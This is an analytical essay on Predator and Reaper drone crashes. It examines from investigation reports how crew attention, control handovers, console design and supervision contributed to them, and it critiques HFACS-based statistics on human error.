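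When the pilot finally acted, he left the autopilot on. He thought an immediate climb would require several keystrokes at his console, but he could have disengaged the autopilot with a button and a trigger on the control stick, then added power for a full-power climb or a steeper turn. The board counted this as an error but did not claim that the right technique would have saved the aircraft. At the rate the aircraft was turning, reversing course would have taken about a minute and a half, three times as long as the pilot had.

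A terrain alert that looked two minutes ahead would therefore probably have prevented the crash, if it had reached the pilot and he had believed it. An alert for any flight below the minimum safe altitude would have been less useful, because it would already have been sounding when the new pilot sat down. The outgoing crew had accepted the height because of the weather and might well have silenced the alert.

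### The tenth approach at Creech

On 11 December 2014, a Reaper crew at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada had seconds to notice a similar danger. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Abbreviated Accident Investigation Board Report* describes a training flight with a student, an instructor and a sensor operator. The student was a qualified Reaper pilot, but this was only his second flight to learn take-offs and landings. The crew had flown nine practice approaches in under an hour. On the last two, the aircraft passed 250 to 400 feet above high ground near the base. The instructor knew about this terrain, but the crew had not discussed it in the preflight briefing.

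On the tenth approach, the instructor told the student to delay his turn so that he would line up with the runway from farther out. The student reduced the engine to idle and lowered the nose, and the aircraft descended at 1,200 feet a minute, the upper end of the normal range. The instructor then told him to descend faster. The student lowered the nose further, and the rate rose to 2,300 feet a minute.

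Soon afterwards, the terrain began to block the radio link, and the video the crew was flying by degraded badly. Four seconds later, the crew tried to climb. The aircraft responded, but it was too close to the ground and crashed. The crew did not know this. After losing the picture completely, they followed the checklist for a lost link, and the student told the control tower that the aircraft should be flying west towards the runway. The controllers could not see the aircraft, but they could see black smoke in the mountains.

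The investigating officer concluded, by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not), that channelized attention had caused the crash. The board in the Predator case had claimed a higher standard, "clear and convincing evidence". Throughout the flight, the student had struggled to hold his ground track (the aircraft's path over the ground), airspeed and height. The instructor wanted to reduce the number of corrections the student had to make, and he concentrated on the ground track and on when to turn. The audio recording contains no discussion of the rate of descent.

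Flight data make it much more likely that the steep descent came from the pilots' commands and not from a mechanical fault. A fault was a reasonable explanation to consider because, the day before, a pilot had reported that this same aircraft descended fast with its engine at idle. Mechanics had replaced a pressure switch, and the engine then passed its check. The investigators found that the aircraft descended at rates similar to those of other Reapers at similar power settings.

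The neglected task was closer to the innermost loop than in Afghanistan. The student was commanding the aircraft's pitch, which directly determined its rate of descent. The instructor was watching the aircraft's position, one loop further out. He had no urgent mission to distract him, unless the lesson counts as one. The student may well have been near the limit of what he could handle. The evidence that the instructor was overloaded is weaker, because he still had time to refine the student's turn.

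Judging by the two previous approaches, the crew had only about 14 to 22 seconds. An aircraft descending at 2,300 feet a minute instead of 1,200 loses an extra 1,100 feet each minute, which would use up a margin of 250 to 400 feet in that time. This estimate is rough because the tenth approach followed a longer path over the ground.

By the random-glance formula, a pilot who compares height and terrain every five minutes on average has about a 7% chance of making no comparison in 13 minutes, and about a 94% chance of making none in 20 seconds. To bring the 20-second figure down to 7%, the pilot would have to compare them about every eight seconds. Periodic checks could have saved the Predator, but at Creech somebody had to watch the descent almost continuously.

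A terrain alert is also harder to design for such a flight. The crew had just flown within 400 feet of the ground twice without harm, so an alert set to a fixed height, such as 500 feet, would have gone off on both approaches. By the tenth, the crew might have been ignoring it. An alert that combined height with the rate of descent could have distinguished the dangerous approach from the safe ones. Whether it would have come early enough depends on how accurately it modelled the ground ahead.

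### A correct height in the wrong place

US Customs and Border Protection lost an MQ-9 in Arizona on 15 May 2023, while the aircraft was returning from a patrol of the Mexican border. The Aviation Safety Network's *Accident General Atomics MQ-9 Reaper N31EJ, Monday 15 May 2023* describes the flight and gives the NTSB's probable cause. The mission had been uneventful, and the aircraft had no faults.

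The airport tower cleared the pilot to descend to 8,000 feet within an assigned block of airspace, and then to 5,700 feet, the height of the airport's landing pattern, once he was ready to begin the approach. Radar service had already ended, and he was flying under visual flight rules, which made him responsible for avoiding terrain. To stay inside the block and clear of scattered cloud at 9,000 feet, he descended in left and right orbits. These gradually moved the aircraft north, towards the Mustang Mountains.

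The pilot had entered 5,700 feet into the autopilot, which was the right height for the airport but too low for the mountains about nine miles northwest of it. As the pilot turned towards the starting point for an automatic landing, the sensor operator saw rising ground on the right of his screen and called it out. The pilot turned left, and the video went black. The last data showed the aircraft at 5,630 feet and still descending. Its landing gear touched one hill, and the aircraft flew on into a second.

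This case resembles the earlier ridge example even more closely than the Predator crash does, because the pilot selected a height below the terrain and the aircraft descended towards it. However, it gives little support to the idea that the mission distracts crews, because the mission was over. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's loss of situation awareness, his grasp of what was happening and what would come next. That describes the outcome but not what he was attending to. The most likely candidates are the cloud, the airspace boundaries and other traffic, because he was manoeuvring to avoid all three. There is no clear sign that together they overloaded him.

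As at Creech, the pilot seems to have been thinking mainly about where the aircraft was over the ground. This may be partly because a map shows an aircraft's position at a glance, whereas to find the clearance above the ground ahead, the pilot may have to look up a height on a chart and do a subtraction. None of the three investigations tested this explanation.

The time available was probably between that of the other two crashes. The aircraft descended through 7,000 feet in its final orbit and was losing 500 to 1,500 feet a minute in its last 30 seconds. At those rates, the descent from 7,000 to 5,630 feet would have taken one to three minutes. The sensor operator warned the pilot directly, which nobody had done in the Predator's first 13 minutes under its new crew, but the sensor operator noticed the ground too late. An automatic alert a minute earlier would probably have been enough.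 The landing gear hit first, which suggests that the aircraft nearly cleared the first hill.

### A recent crash with a different cause

These accidents show that crews can fly a working aircraft into the ground while they attend to something else, but they don't show how often this happens. Task & Purpose's *The Iran war took a toll on the Air Force's Reaper fleet* counts 12 Reapers lost to non-combat accidents in Air Force reports going back to 2021. The causes include mechanical failures, such as a propeller that came off in flight, and pilot mistakes, which did not necessarily involve the mission or the terrain.

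One example is a crash in Africa on 11 February 2024, which Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released* attributes mainly to a missed checklist step. After starting an automatic take-off, the pilot should have moved the throttle to 100% but did not. This did no harm while the automatic system controlled the engine, but when the pilot switched to manual control, the thrust fell and the aircraft came down beyond the end of the runway.

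According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pilot Errors Led to $25 Million Loss of MQ-9 Drone in Africa*, the pilot switched off the automatic system 21 seconds after take-off and took over the flying with the throttle in the wrong position. The investigators thought that 18 seconds should have been more than enough to work out the problem and respond. The failure was in the innermost loop, but the pilot had not left that loop for an outer one. A terrain alert could have warned the crew that the aircraft was too low, but not that it needed more power.

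## What happens to attention when control changes hands or equipment fails?

In the 2024 crash in Africa, the throttle was already in the wrong position when the pilot took over from the automatic system. The same danger exists when a pilot takes over from an autopilot, another crew or another console, because the settings controlling the aircraft can change at the handover.

A change of control also creates work, because the incoming crew has to run checklists and catch up on the flight, as the crew in the October 2009 crash was doing. A fault creates work too, because somebody has to diagnose it and usually calls for help. These tasks attract attention easily, since a checklist always has a next item and a colleague on the telephone expects an answer. A changed autopilot setting is easier to miss because it may show up only as a different number on a display.

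According to the SEEV model, pilots who expect nothing new from the height display after hours of steady flight may miss the number it shows. Their expectation is out of date as soon as the settings change.

### The iris lever at Nogales

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) lost a Predator B, which the Air Force calls the Reaper, near Nogales, Arizona, on 25 April 2006. The aircraft was patrolling the Mexican border on a clear night. Its pilot worked for the manufacturer, General Atomics. He shared the ground control station with a Border Patrol agent, who operated the camera, and two other General Atomics employees, an avionics technician and a sensor operator.

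The station had two nearly identical consoles, and the pilot could fly the aircraft from either. Each had a "condition lever" whose function depended on the console's role. On the console that was flying the aircraft, the forward position opened the engine's fuel valve, the middle position closed it, and the back position turned the propeller blades edge-on to the airflow. On the camera console, the lever opened, locked or narrowed the camera's iris. Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle.

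According to the NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007), one of the pilot's screens went blank after he took over at 03:00, then came back with frozen data. He decided to move to the camera console, and the agent left the station. The pilot did not use the five-item checklist for the switch, and he told investigators that he was in a "hurry". He remembered checking two of the items, that the stability system was on and that the ignition was "hot". The other three were to match the positions of the levers on the two consoles.

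When control passed to the second console at 03:32:57, the lever was in the middle position, which cut off the engine's fuel. An engine warning appeared four seconds later.

The pilot probably had more time than he thought. The autopilot's height, speed and heading holds were on, so the aircraft would probably have flown steadily while he read five lines. He could not confirm this because his screen was frozen. But the technician remembered that he had phoned for support before the switch, so a short delay evidently did no harm.

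After the switch, the pilot noticed that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to CBP, explains that the second console was set up for the camera, so its main display did not show the engine data. The engine warning was on a lower display, among other highlighted warnings in no order of priority. The station also used the same alarm tone for every fault, and the technician who heard it thought it meant the loss of the satellite link.

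The technician remembered the pilot saying that the second console had frozen too, but it had not. The NTSB judged that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly.

The crew switched off the radio terminal on the ground to send the aircraft onto its preprogrammed route for a lost link. The pilot expected it to climb to 15,000 feet on that route. This was a sensible response to two frozen consoles, but the aircraft could not climb because its engine had stopped. To save its battery, it shut down its transponder, which reports its height to air traffic control, and the satellite link, which its automatic restart system needed. It glided out of radio contact and crashed about 17 minutes after the switch, within 100 yards of a house.

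Even with a working engine, the aircraft would first have headed for 9,000 feet instead of 15,000. The pilot who set up the flight had entered the lower altitude, and nobody had changed it as the aircraft moved to an area that required a higher one.

This crash does not fit well with the claim that crews neglect an inner loop while occupied with an outer one. The camera operator had left, so the mission was not competing for the pilot's attention, and the pilot did notice the loss of height. He looked for the cause in the console, but it was in the engine. This may be an example of channelized attention, since everyone was primed to suspect a frozen screen after an earlier one. But even a pilot who looked only at the flight displays would have had to pick out one warning from many.

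### Pilot, console or organization?

The NTSB found that the probable causes were the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of a flight instructor from the station. It listed the contributing factors as repeated console lockups that nobody had resolved, the manufacturer's inadequate maintenance procedures, and CBP's inadequate oversight.

The instructor's absence mattered because the pilot was not fully qualified. He had 519 hours on the older Predator A, whose console has no condition lever, but only 27 on the Predator B. He had not completed five training events, including handovers on the ground and in the air. A CBP official who was still in training had verbally agreed to let the pilot fly if an instructor was physically present. The instructor was in a hangar across the ramp. When he reached the station, he looked at the levers and said they were in the wrong positions.

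The lockups had become routine, with 16 listed in a log in the station since the previous December. Two had happened just before this flight, and the technician cleared them by swapping the processor cards of the two consoles. The NTSB pointed out that this swap may simply move the fault to the backup console.

At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Carrigan, Long and colleagues reanalysed the accident in *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, using HFACS, which sorts causes into four levels. They classed the skipped checklist as an unsafe act, along with the agent's departure and the technician's failure to act as co-pilot. They classed the lever's design and the restart system's dependence on the satellite link as preconditions for unsafe acts, and the instructor's absence as a failure of supervision. At the organizational level, they listed the lack of a simulator, confused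 responsibility for approving pilots, insufficient reliability analysis, and complacency about maintenance and training.

Carrigan and colleagues argue that the NTSB concentrated on operators' errors, which they regard as likely results of faulty design and poor management. But the NTSB's findings also cover supervision, maintenance and oversight, and its letter criticizes CBP for not requiring the manufacturer to do a full safety assessment. The two analyses differ mainly in emphasis. The NTSB's first probable cause is what the pilot failed to do, whereas Carrigan and colleagues ask why the system allowed one omission to stop the engine.

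In an earlier incident, in July 2004, the engine of a very similar aircraft operated by the US Coast Guard stopped after its crew switched operating positions and the fuel was cut off. The crew restarted the engine. The NTSB cited the incident as evidence that the design, which gave one lever two functions, was unsafe when crews did not follow the procedure.

Cummings, who made the claim about "numerous Predator crashes" with other colleagues in 2007, was also on the MIT team that reanalysed the Nogales crash. The team traced the most immediate cause to mode confusion, in which a person expects a system to behave one way while it is in a mode that makes it behave another way. The crash happened before the 2007 claim was published, so it may have been among those Cummings and colleagues had in mind. If so, it would be a weak example, because the MIT team did not describe a pilot who had neglected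 an inner loop for an outer one.

### A stall during the handover checklist

On 7 June 2016, a much more experienced crew lost a Reaper over the Nevada Test and Training Range less than three minutes after taking it over. Both were qualified instructors, and the pilot had 767 hours on the Reaper. They were preparing the aircraft for a student's flight. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on the crash found no fault in the aircraft.

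The launch crew handed over the aircraft with the autopilot holding 8,500 feet. The new crew had not noticed that their console had a stored minimum height of 9,000 feet. In altitude hold, the autopilot flies at the higher of the selected height and the minimum, but the console had not yet sent the minimum to the aircraft. As part of the handover checklist, the new crew changed the lost-link heading. This sent all the stored settings at once, including the minimum, and the aircraft began to climb.

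| Seconds after the climb began | What the aircraft was doing | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Climbing through 8,900 feet | The sensor operator pointed out the climb, and the pilot switched to a manual mode |
| 34 | Flying at its stall speed, nose still up | The pilot identified the stored minimum as the cause and planned to lower it |
| 46 | Flying another 9 knots slower | The crew changed the minimum to 8,000 feet |
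| 56 | Descending, with the speed too low | The pilot raised the power from 6% to 97% |
| 88 | Hitting the ground | The crew had already lost the picture |

The manual mode turned off the speed hold, the altitude hold and the stall protection. It also left the nose pointing 9.5 degrees up and cut the engine to about 30% power. An aircraft in that state slows down until its wings no longer produce enough lift. The pilot then reduced power further, to 6%, because he expected to descend and did not want to gain speed, but he did not lower the nose.

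The stored minimum probably had no effect by then, because it applied to altitude hold, which the pilot had switched off. He and the sensor operator spent 12 seconds correcting it while the aircraft was already at its stall speed.

The loss of control came 28 seconds after the first stall warning. The early warnings were yellow and silent, and a later one was red and audible. The board attributed the crash to the pilot's decision to put the handover checklist first and his failure to notice the warnings and recover in time. The pilot said, "At that moment in time I was prioritizing the [handover] checklist."

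This accident is the best match so far for the claim that crews neglect an inner loop while occupied with an outer one. The crew was working on settings for the navigation loop when the flight-control loop needed attention. Lowering the nose and adding power in time would almost certainly have saved the aircraft. But the pilot reduced power with the nose up, which suggests that he also misunderstood what the aircraft would do after he changed modes.

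A rule to complete the checklist first would have prevented the Nogales crash, but it would have encouraged the one in Nevada, where the pilot needed to set his checklist aside. A better rule would be to confirm that the aircraft is flying safely before starting the checklist and again whenever something unexpected happens. Under that rule, the unexpected climb in Nevada would have prompted the pilot to check the speed and the nose angle.

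Another Reaper had stalled on the same range on 5 December 2012. The U.S. Air Force found that the aircraft's throttle was misconfigured and produced reverse thrust when the pilot turned off the altitude hold. The pilot turned back because of what seemed to be an engine problem and let the speed fall too low. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that contract technicians had made the faulty settings, and that another pilot missed them during the preflight inspection because he did not complete the checklist. Diagnosing the engine may have drawn the mission pilot's attention away from the airspeed, but reverse thrust was also slowing the aircraft.

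### Two Predators and a one-way link

A remote crew sends control inputs to the aircraft over a command link and receives video and instrument readings over a return link. If the command link fails, the aircraft flies its emergency route. If only the return link fails, the aircraft still responds to the controls, but the crew cannot see the result. Two Predator crews faced the second kind of failure within five weeks of each other in 2016 and made opposite mistakes.

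On 2 February, a landing crew took over a Predator that was returning early with a suspected engine fault. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on this crash confirms that the turbocharger was underperforming, but the aircraft could still hold 10,000 feet. The pilot had the sensor operator run a turbocharger checklist, then descended to test the engine again. He also selected the landing configuration, which switched off the stall protection.

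The video and readings then began to freeze, and 20 seconds later the pilot said they had lost the link. The sensor operator found he could still move the camera, which meant commands were getting through. The pilot did not run the correct checklist, which would have put the aircraft on its emergency route. The sensor operator announced a stall. About 40 seconds later, with the engine at idle, the pilot commanded a large left rudder and roll input, and the aircraft went into a spin and did not recover.

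The board found that the cause was the failure to run the checklist for a lost return link. It treated the turbocharger as a contributing factor because it was "a major distraction". According to the report, however, the pilot did not run the checklist because he worried that the weakened aircraft could not stay up long enough to clear a populated area on its way to the emergency orbit. The board thought the aircraft had enough thrust. If the pilot weighed the risk and misjudged it, distraction does not fully explain his decision.

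The claim about neglected inner loops only partly fits this crash. The turbocharger took up attention while the link was failing, but the pilot was also trying to fly the aircraft using readings he could not trust. Looking at the display more often might have made things worse. The board's human-factors analysis coded the accident as spatial disorientation, a false sense of the aircraft's position or motion.

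The 8 March crew made the opposite mistake and thought that its commands were not getting through. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2017), the pilot had only 74 hours on the Predator. An instructor had joined the crew without prior arrangement. During a discussion of climb speeds, the pilot and sensor operator forgot to update a waypoint on the emergency route. When the pilot tried to correct it, his console locked up and the link failed at the same moment.

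Each of the two faults had its own checklist, but no checklist covered both together. The pilot and sensor operator wanted to deal with the console first. The instructor told them to start with the link, but the first step on that checklist was to disable the command link, which they could not do from a locked console. They returned to the console checklist and switched to the second console about 12 minutes after the lockup.

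The picture came back for five to seven seconds and showed the aircraft on its emergency route. Staff at the satellite station then cut the command link, and the instructor asked them to restore it. The command link came back, but the return link did not. Without a picture, the crew assumed the aircraft was still flying itself home.

The aircraft was in fact responding to the second console. A lever on that console that had controlled the camera's zoom before the switch was now the throttle, and it was at idle. The autopilot was holding airspeed, which it could do without power only by descending. The aircraft turned back towards its earlier heading, dropped out of radar coverage eight minutes after the switch and probably hit the ground seven minutes later.

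In the board's opinion, the cause was the lost return link and the lack of any reasonably discernible sign that commands were still getting through, combined with the idle throttle and the speed hold. Watching the height display more closely could not have helped, because it was receiving no readings. Air traffic control might have been able to report the descent while the aircraft was still on radar, but the crew would have needed a reason to doubt that the aircraft was safe.

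The board coded the idle throttle as "unintentional operation of equipment", which is a loose fit because the definition refers to someone's movements activating a control, and here the problem was that nobody moved the lever. The comparison with Nogales is more informative. The pilot there skipped the checklist items for matching the levers, whereas the March 2016 crew completed its checklist, which had no such item for the throttle. A console that changes a lever's function without moving the lever can therefore leave a control wrongly set even when the crew follows the procedure, which strengthens Carrigan and colleagues' case for blaming design.

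### When another voice joins in

The instructor's presence on 8 March also left it unclear who was in charge. The pilot thought the instructor had taken over responsibility for saving the aircraft, while the instructor thought the pilot was handling the emergency. The board listed the instructor's unscheduled presence as a contributing factor because it increased confusion. At Nogales, by contrast, the instructor might well have saved the aircraft had he been in the station, since he recognized the problem as soon as he saw the levers.

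A supervisor played a larger part in the loss of an MQ-9 on 3 September 2023. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report*, an Ohio crew was flying the aircraft back to Africa after a mission in the Middle East when its starter-generator failed. A second generator could still power the systems needed for flight, but the satellite link was running on a battery, so the crew had limited time to send the aircraft instructions.

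The pilot diagnosed the fault correctly but made many errors in the checklist. He calculated the remaining flight time as though both generators had failed. The operations supervisor cast doubt on the correct diagnosis by telling him to reset the generator, a step reserved for an aircraft that the crew had judged unrecoverable.

The crew planned a crash landing at a forward base. The supervisor directed the pilot to climb and lower the landing gear, which slowed the aircraft and reduced its chance of reaching the base. The crew decided instead to ditch it in the sea near a US vessel and set it circling over the water. The battery then failed, which cut the link to the aircraft.

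The aircraft flew on for more than two hours until it ran out of fuel. At any time before the battery failed, the crew could have saved it by setting its emergency route back to the launch crew. The supervisor was the only person talking to the launch crew and the air operations centres, so the people best placed to correct the mistake heard only the supervisor's account.

This was mainly a failure of diagnosis and decision-making. The flight-control loop worked until the fuel ran out, and the navigation loop kept the aircraft circling where the crew had told it to. The most urgent task was to enter a route home while the satellite link still worked, but the crew did not do this, apparently because they believed the aircraft could not get home. The supervisor's advice took up the pilot's attention, but it did more harm by reinforcing that belief.

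Air Combat Command describes a similar sequence on 24 November 2015, when a starter-generator failure and then a ground control station error led to the intentional crash of a Reaper. In both cases the aircraft kept flying after the first fault, and the crew crashed it on purpose after something else went wrong on the ground.

### The wrong lever is not the wrong loop

On 25 June 2020, a Reaper crashed at Syracuse, New York, after its pilot confused a lever with the one next to it. This was a slip, in which a person intends the right action but performs another. A pilot can make this mistake even while attending to the right loop at the right moment, so checking the height more often would not prevent it.

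At Nogales and in the crash of 8 March 2016, the pilots switched consoles but failed to move a lever whose position now had a different effect. These omissions differ from the slip at Syracuse, but in all three crashes the layout or function of the controls made the mistake easy. Redesigning the console could therefore prevent such mistakes without changing where pilots look.

Attention still affects what happens after a slip or an omission. The Coast Guard crew restarted its engine in 2004, while the Nogales crew spent its time on the console and the link. Hurry and distraction can also make such mistakes more likely. An investigator who finds a lever in the wrong position therefore has to explain both how it got there and why nobody corrected it in time. Misdirected attention may explain only the delay.

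Among the accidents in which control changed hands or equipment failed, only the Nevada stall of June 2016 clearly fits the claim that crews neglect an inner loop while occupied with an outer one. The crash of 2 February 2016 partly fits it, and the 2012 stall may too. The Nogales and Syracuse accidents, the crash of 8 March 2016 and the 2023 loss fit it poorly.

Even the Nevada stall differs from the failure that Cummings and colleagues described, because the pilot was occupied with a handover checklist rather than the mission. The flight was to prepare the aircraft for a student. On 2 February 2016, a turbocharger fault competed for the crew's attention on the way home. Monitoring the aircraft's health and following procedures are meant to keep it safe, but they can distract a crew from flying as much as a camera can.

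## How often do accident records blame attention, and can the coding be trusted?

A single accident report can show how a crew lost track of its aircraft, but not how often this happens. To estimate that, researchers have sorted reports on uncrewed aircraft by cause, often using the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). They attribute from about a sixth to four-fifths of accidents to human error, depending on the aircraft, the years and the method. Most of the published totals do not separate failures of attention from other human errors.

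### How HFACS codes an accident

HFACS grew out of the "Swiss cheese" model of the psychologist James Reason, which pictures an organization's safeguards as slices of cheese with holes in them. An accident happens when the holes line up. Douglas Wiegmann and Scott Shappell turned this picture into a list of categories that investigators could use, and developed it on accident reports from the US Navy and Marine Corps. Taranto (2013), in *A Human Factors Analysis of USAF Remotely Piloted Aircraft Mishaps*, describes the US Department of Defense's version, which has four tiers:

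- Unsafe acts are errors of skill, judgement or perception, and deliberate violations.
- Preconditions are the state of the crew and its surroundings, such as fatigue, poor communication or a badly designed console.
- Supervision covers inadequate oversight, badly planned operations and known problems that nobody corrected.
- Organizational influences include budgets, procedures and the culture of the service.

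The tiers contain 20 categories, which are divided into detailed codes called nanocodes. The investigator marks each nanocode as present or absent. Most accidents receive several, and the 88 accidents that Taranto analysed had 573 in total, an average of about 6.5 each.

Suppose the surveillance aircraft hits a hill while its pilot is helping the sensor operator follow a van. An investigator might code the pilot's late climb as an error of judgement, and both his absorption in the video and the lack of a terrain display as preconditions. If the squadron had paired two inexperienced people, the investigator would code that under supervision, and a cut in simulator training under organizational influences.

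In the Department of Defense version that investigators used for Taranto's accidents, channelized attention is a precondition, in a category called "cognitive factors" that also includes confusion. Task misprioritization is an unsafe act, under "judgment and decision-making errors". Neither category's total therefore measures attention alone, and one lapse can count toward both. The board in the October 2009 Predator crash, for example, cited factors in both categories.

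### Rival figures for human error

Williams (2004), in *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data*, collected what the US military services would release: 74 Army accidents from 1989 to 2004, 239 Navy mishaps from 1986 to 2002, and public summaries of 15 severe Air Force accidents from 1999 to 2003. Many entries were one sentence long. He relied on the causes given in the reports, the opinions of safety staff and his own judgement.

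Human factors were involved in 21% to 68% of accidents, depending on the aircraft. The share was lowest for the Army's Shadow, at 5 of 24. The Shadow takes off from a launcher and normally lands automatically, so it has no external pilot to make the errors that were so common on the Hunter. For most of the aircraft, mechanical and electrical failures caused more accidents than people did.

Williams divided the human-factors accidents into problems with alerts, display design, procedures, skill and "other", with no named category for attention. In one accident, the pilots of a Hunter did not notice that the autopilot was off. Williams classified it under display design because no display showed the autopilot's status. Another coder could reasonably have attributed it to inattention.

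In *The Role of Human Causal Factors*, Manning, Rash and colleagues (2004) examined 56 US Army accidents from fiscal years 1995 to 2003 and found human error in 18 of them (32%). About 61% of those 18 involved an unsafe act. Williams reports that decision errors were the most common kind, occurring in a third of the 18. With only 18 cases, recoding one accident changes a percentage by more than five points. Manning and colleagues acknowledged that their coding was partly subjective and that some reports lacked detail.

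Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable studied 221 accidents from 1994 to 2003 across all the US services. According to Adams (2005), they found human factors in 133 of them, or 60.2%. Taranto gives 79% for the Air Force accidents in their sample. Nullmeyer, Herz and colleagues (2007), in *Birds of Prey*, report a figure of 68% from what appears to be the same study. DroneLife (2026) was still repeating the 60.2% figure 23 years after the last accident in the sample.

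Analysts disagreed even about the same aircraft. Nullmeyer and colleagues point out that Williams found human factors in 67% of Predator accidents, while a Pentagon reliability study attributed 16% of Predator failures to human error. Part of the gap comes from what each analyst counted. A failure that causes no damage is not an accident, and human factors can contribute to an accident without human error being its main cause.

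Some writers have overstated what the counts show. Merlin's slides from a NASA research centre, *Human Factors in Accidents Involving Remotely Piloted Aircraft*, state that human factors account for "by far, the greater percentage" of mishaps, then give the range as 21% to 68%. Williams had reported the same range but concluded that equipment was the larger cause for most aircraft.

### How the balance has moved

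Nullmeyer and colleagues reviewed all 30 of the Air Force's Class A Predator accidents (those causing a death or more than $1 million in damage) through fiscal year 2006. The Air Force Safety Center had attributed 6 of the first 15 mainly to operators, and 12 of the last 15. Koch (2021), in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety*, reports a later rise for the Army's Shadow.

| Aircraft and fiscal years | Accidents | Share attributed to human error | Source |
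|---|---|---|---|
| Predator, 1997–2003 | 15, Class A | 40% (operators) | Nullmeyer and colleagues |
| Predator, 2004–2006 | 15, Class A | 80% (operators) | Nullmeyer and colleagues |
| Predator and Reaper, 2006–2011 | 149, Classes A to C | 59% | Taranto |
| Shadow, 2016–2018 | Not stated | 17% | Koch |
| Shadow, 2019–2021 | Not stated | 40% | Koch |

Human error can account for a larger share of accidents even when crews are not making more mistakes. The Predator's accident rate per flying hour in 2004–2006 was less than half the earlier rate. If the operators' share doubled over the same period, accidents attributed to operators became slightly less frequent per hour. The aircraft had improved faster than the people or their consoles. The Shadow's accident rate, by contrast, nearly doubled over five years while the human share also rose, so its crews, or the units that trained and supervised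 them, were having more accidents per hour.

The balance between operator error and equipment failure also hasn't moved steadily in one direction. *Training Interventions to Reduce Air Force Predator Mishaps* (Nullmeyer and Montijo, 2009) reports that Predator accidents attributed to operators fell in fiscal years 2007 and 2008, although the total number of accidents rose. According to Koch's figures, equipment failures still caused most of the Army's mishaps in 2021. For the Gray Eagle, a larger Army aircraft, human error accounted for an average of 41% of mishaps over five years.

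Technical causes are also the most common in reports on civil drones. *Identifying Human Factor Causes of Remotely Piloted Aircraft System Safety Occurrences* (2025) covers 290 Australian reports from May 2008 to December 2019 and classes human factors as a leading cause in 100 of them. These include 15 bird strikes and 9 cases of trouble with wind, which HFACS counts as preconditions, though few people would call them human error. The other 76 were mostly errors of skill or perception, and in 21 of them the pilot misjudged a distance.

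El Safany and Bromfield (2025), in *A human factors accident analysis framework for UAV loss of control*, studied British accident reports from April 2015 to July 2021. They classed 60 of 64 events as loss of control. Design and manufacturing errors were the most common cause, with 22 events. They also report that accidents fell from 24 in 2019 to 8 in 2021, after new regulations, but the 2021 figure covers only seven months, and they had no count of flights in either year.

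### How much of it is attention?

Tvaryanas and Thompson (2008), in *Recurrent error pathways in HFACS data*, came closer to isolating attention. They analysed the 48 cases that involved the crew, out of all 95 Predator mishaps and safety incidents reported to the Air Force Safety Center in fiscal years 1997 to 2005. They used principal component analysis to find categories that tend to occur in the same accidents.

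The analysis found four recurrent pathways, each linking one kind of unsafe act to one or more underlying conditions. Two of the pathways together accounted for 57% of the crew-related mishaps (about 27 accidents, or 29% of all 95). Both were consistent with errors of situation awareness that began with how the crew perceived its surroundings. Organizational factors and equipment design were the underlying conditions behind most of the mishaps.

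Situation awareness involves more than attention. A pilot can look at the right display and misread it, or lose situation awareness because a link fails, as the crew did in the March 2016 Predator crash. The 57% is therefore best read as the share in which misdirected attention might have played a part.

The Air Force's later accidents show a similar pattern. Investigators cited cognitive factors in 39 of the 88 human-error accidents in fiscal years 2006 to 2011, which is 44% of those accidents and 26% of all 149 in Taranto's database. They cited judgement and decision-making errors, the category that includes task misprioritization, in 30 of the 88. The published analyses report only categories, so it is unknown how many of these accidents involved attention or priority.

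Other work does not separate attention's share of accidents from that of other failings. Montijo, Kaiser and colleagues list four problems that often appeared in Predator accidents: channelized attention, task misprioritization, poor crew coordination and choosing the wrong course of action. Koch uses the Army's five headings for human failure (leader, support, training, standards and individual), none of which is attention. His examples are mostly missed steps, such as failing to load terrain data, after which an aircraft flew into the ground. Someone may have missed that step because of a distraction, but the classification would not record the distraction.

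### One control station, two aircraft

The Air Force flew the Predator and the much faster Reaper from the same kind of ground control station, with pilots who had the same qualifications. *Impact of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Type on Operations* (Tvaryanas and Maupin, 2013) treated this as a natural experiment. Investigators should have found different mistakes in Predator and Reaper accidents if the aircraft determined which mistakes crews made, and similar mistakes if the station mattered more.

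The study used the same 88 human-error accidents as Taranto, 69 with Predators and 19 with Reapers. It fitted a statistical model for each kind of unsafe act to see which underlying conditions, and which aircraft, were associated with it. The final models included features of the station but not aircraft type. When investigators cited the technological environment, the odds of a judgement error were about 3 times as high, and the odds of a misperception were nearly 8 times as high. When they cited cognitive factors, the odds of an error of skill were about 4 times as high.

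Tvaryanas and Maupin concluded that medical standards for remote pilots should be based mainly on where the pilot works. Taranto likewise argued for tying human performance requirements to the station. Both views fit the Nogales and March 2016 crashes, in which console design played a part.

However, the experiment does not fully support the conclusion, because it compared two aircraft flown from the same kind of station. It therefore did not test whether changing the station would matter. It was also too small to rule out an effect of the aircraft, as Tvaryanas and Maupin acknowledge. The strongest hint of a difference was in cognitive factors, which include attention. Investigators cited them in 39% of the Predator accidents and 63% of the Reaper accidents. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval for that gap runs from about zero to 49 percentage points.

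The links between categories may also come partly from the coding. An investigator who decides that a pilot misperceived something will naturally look for a display that misled the pilot, and may code both. The odds of 8 to 1 are uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 31.

### Judging priorities after the crash

Investigators know how the flight ended, so they can tell that, for example, the aircraft's height mattered and a radio call did not. The crew's attention to the call can then look like a failure of attention. Hindsight can affect whether investigators code an accident as channelized attention, because the definition requires them to judge that the neglected cue was at least as important as the one the crew attended to. David Woods, a researcher on human error whom Taranto cites, regards the label "human error" as prejudicial and thinks it hides more than it reveals.

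The objection is strongest when the crew was attending to something else urgent, and doing so would have looked sensible had the flight ended well. It is weaker when someone could have worked out beforehand what most needed attention. In October 2009, for example, the crew could have worked out from their charts that the aircraft was too low. Its height would have deserved attention even if the aircraft had missed the mountain. A useful test is therefore whether a competent colleague, knowing only what the crew could have known, would have told them to look at something else.

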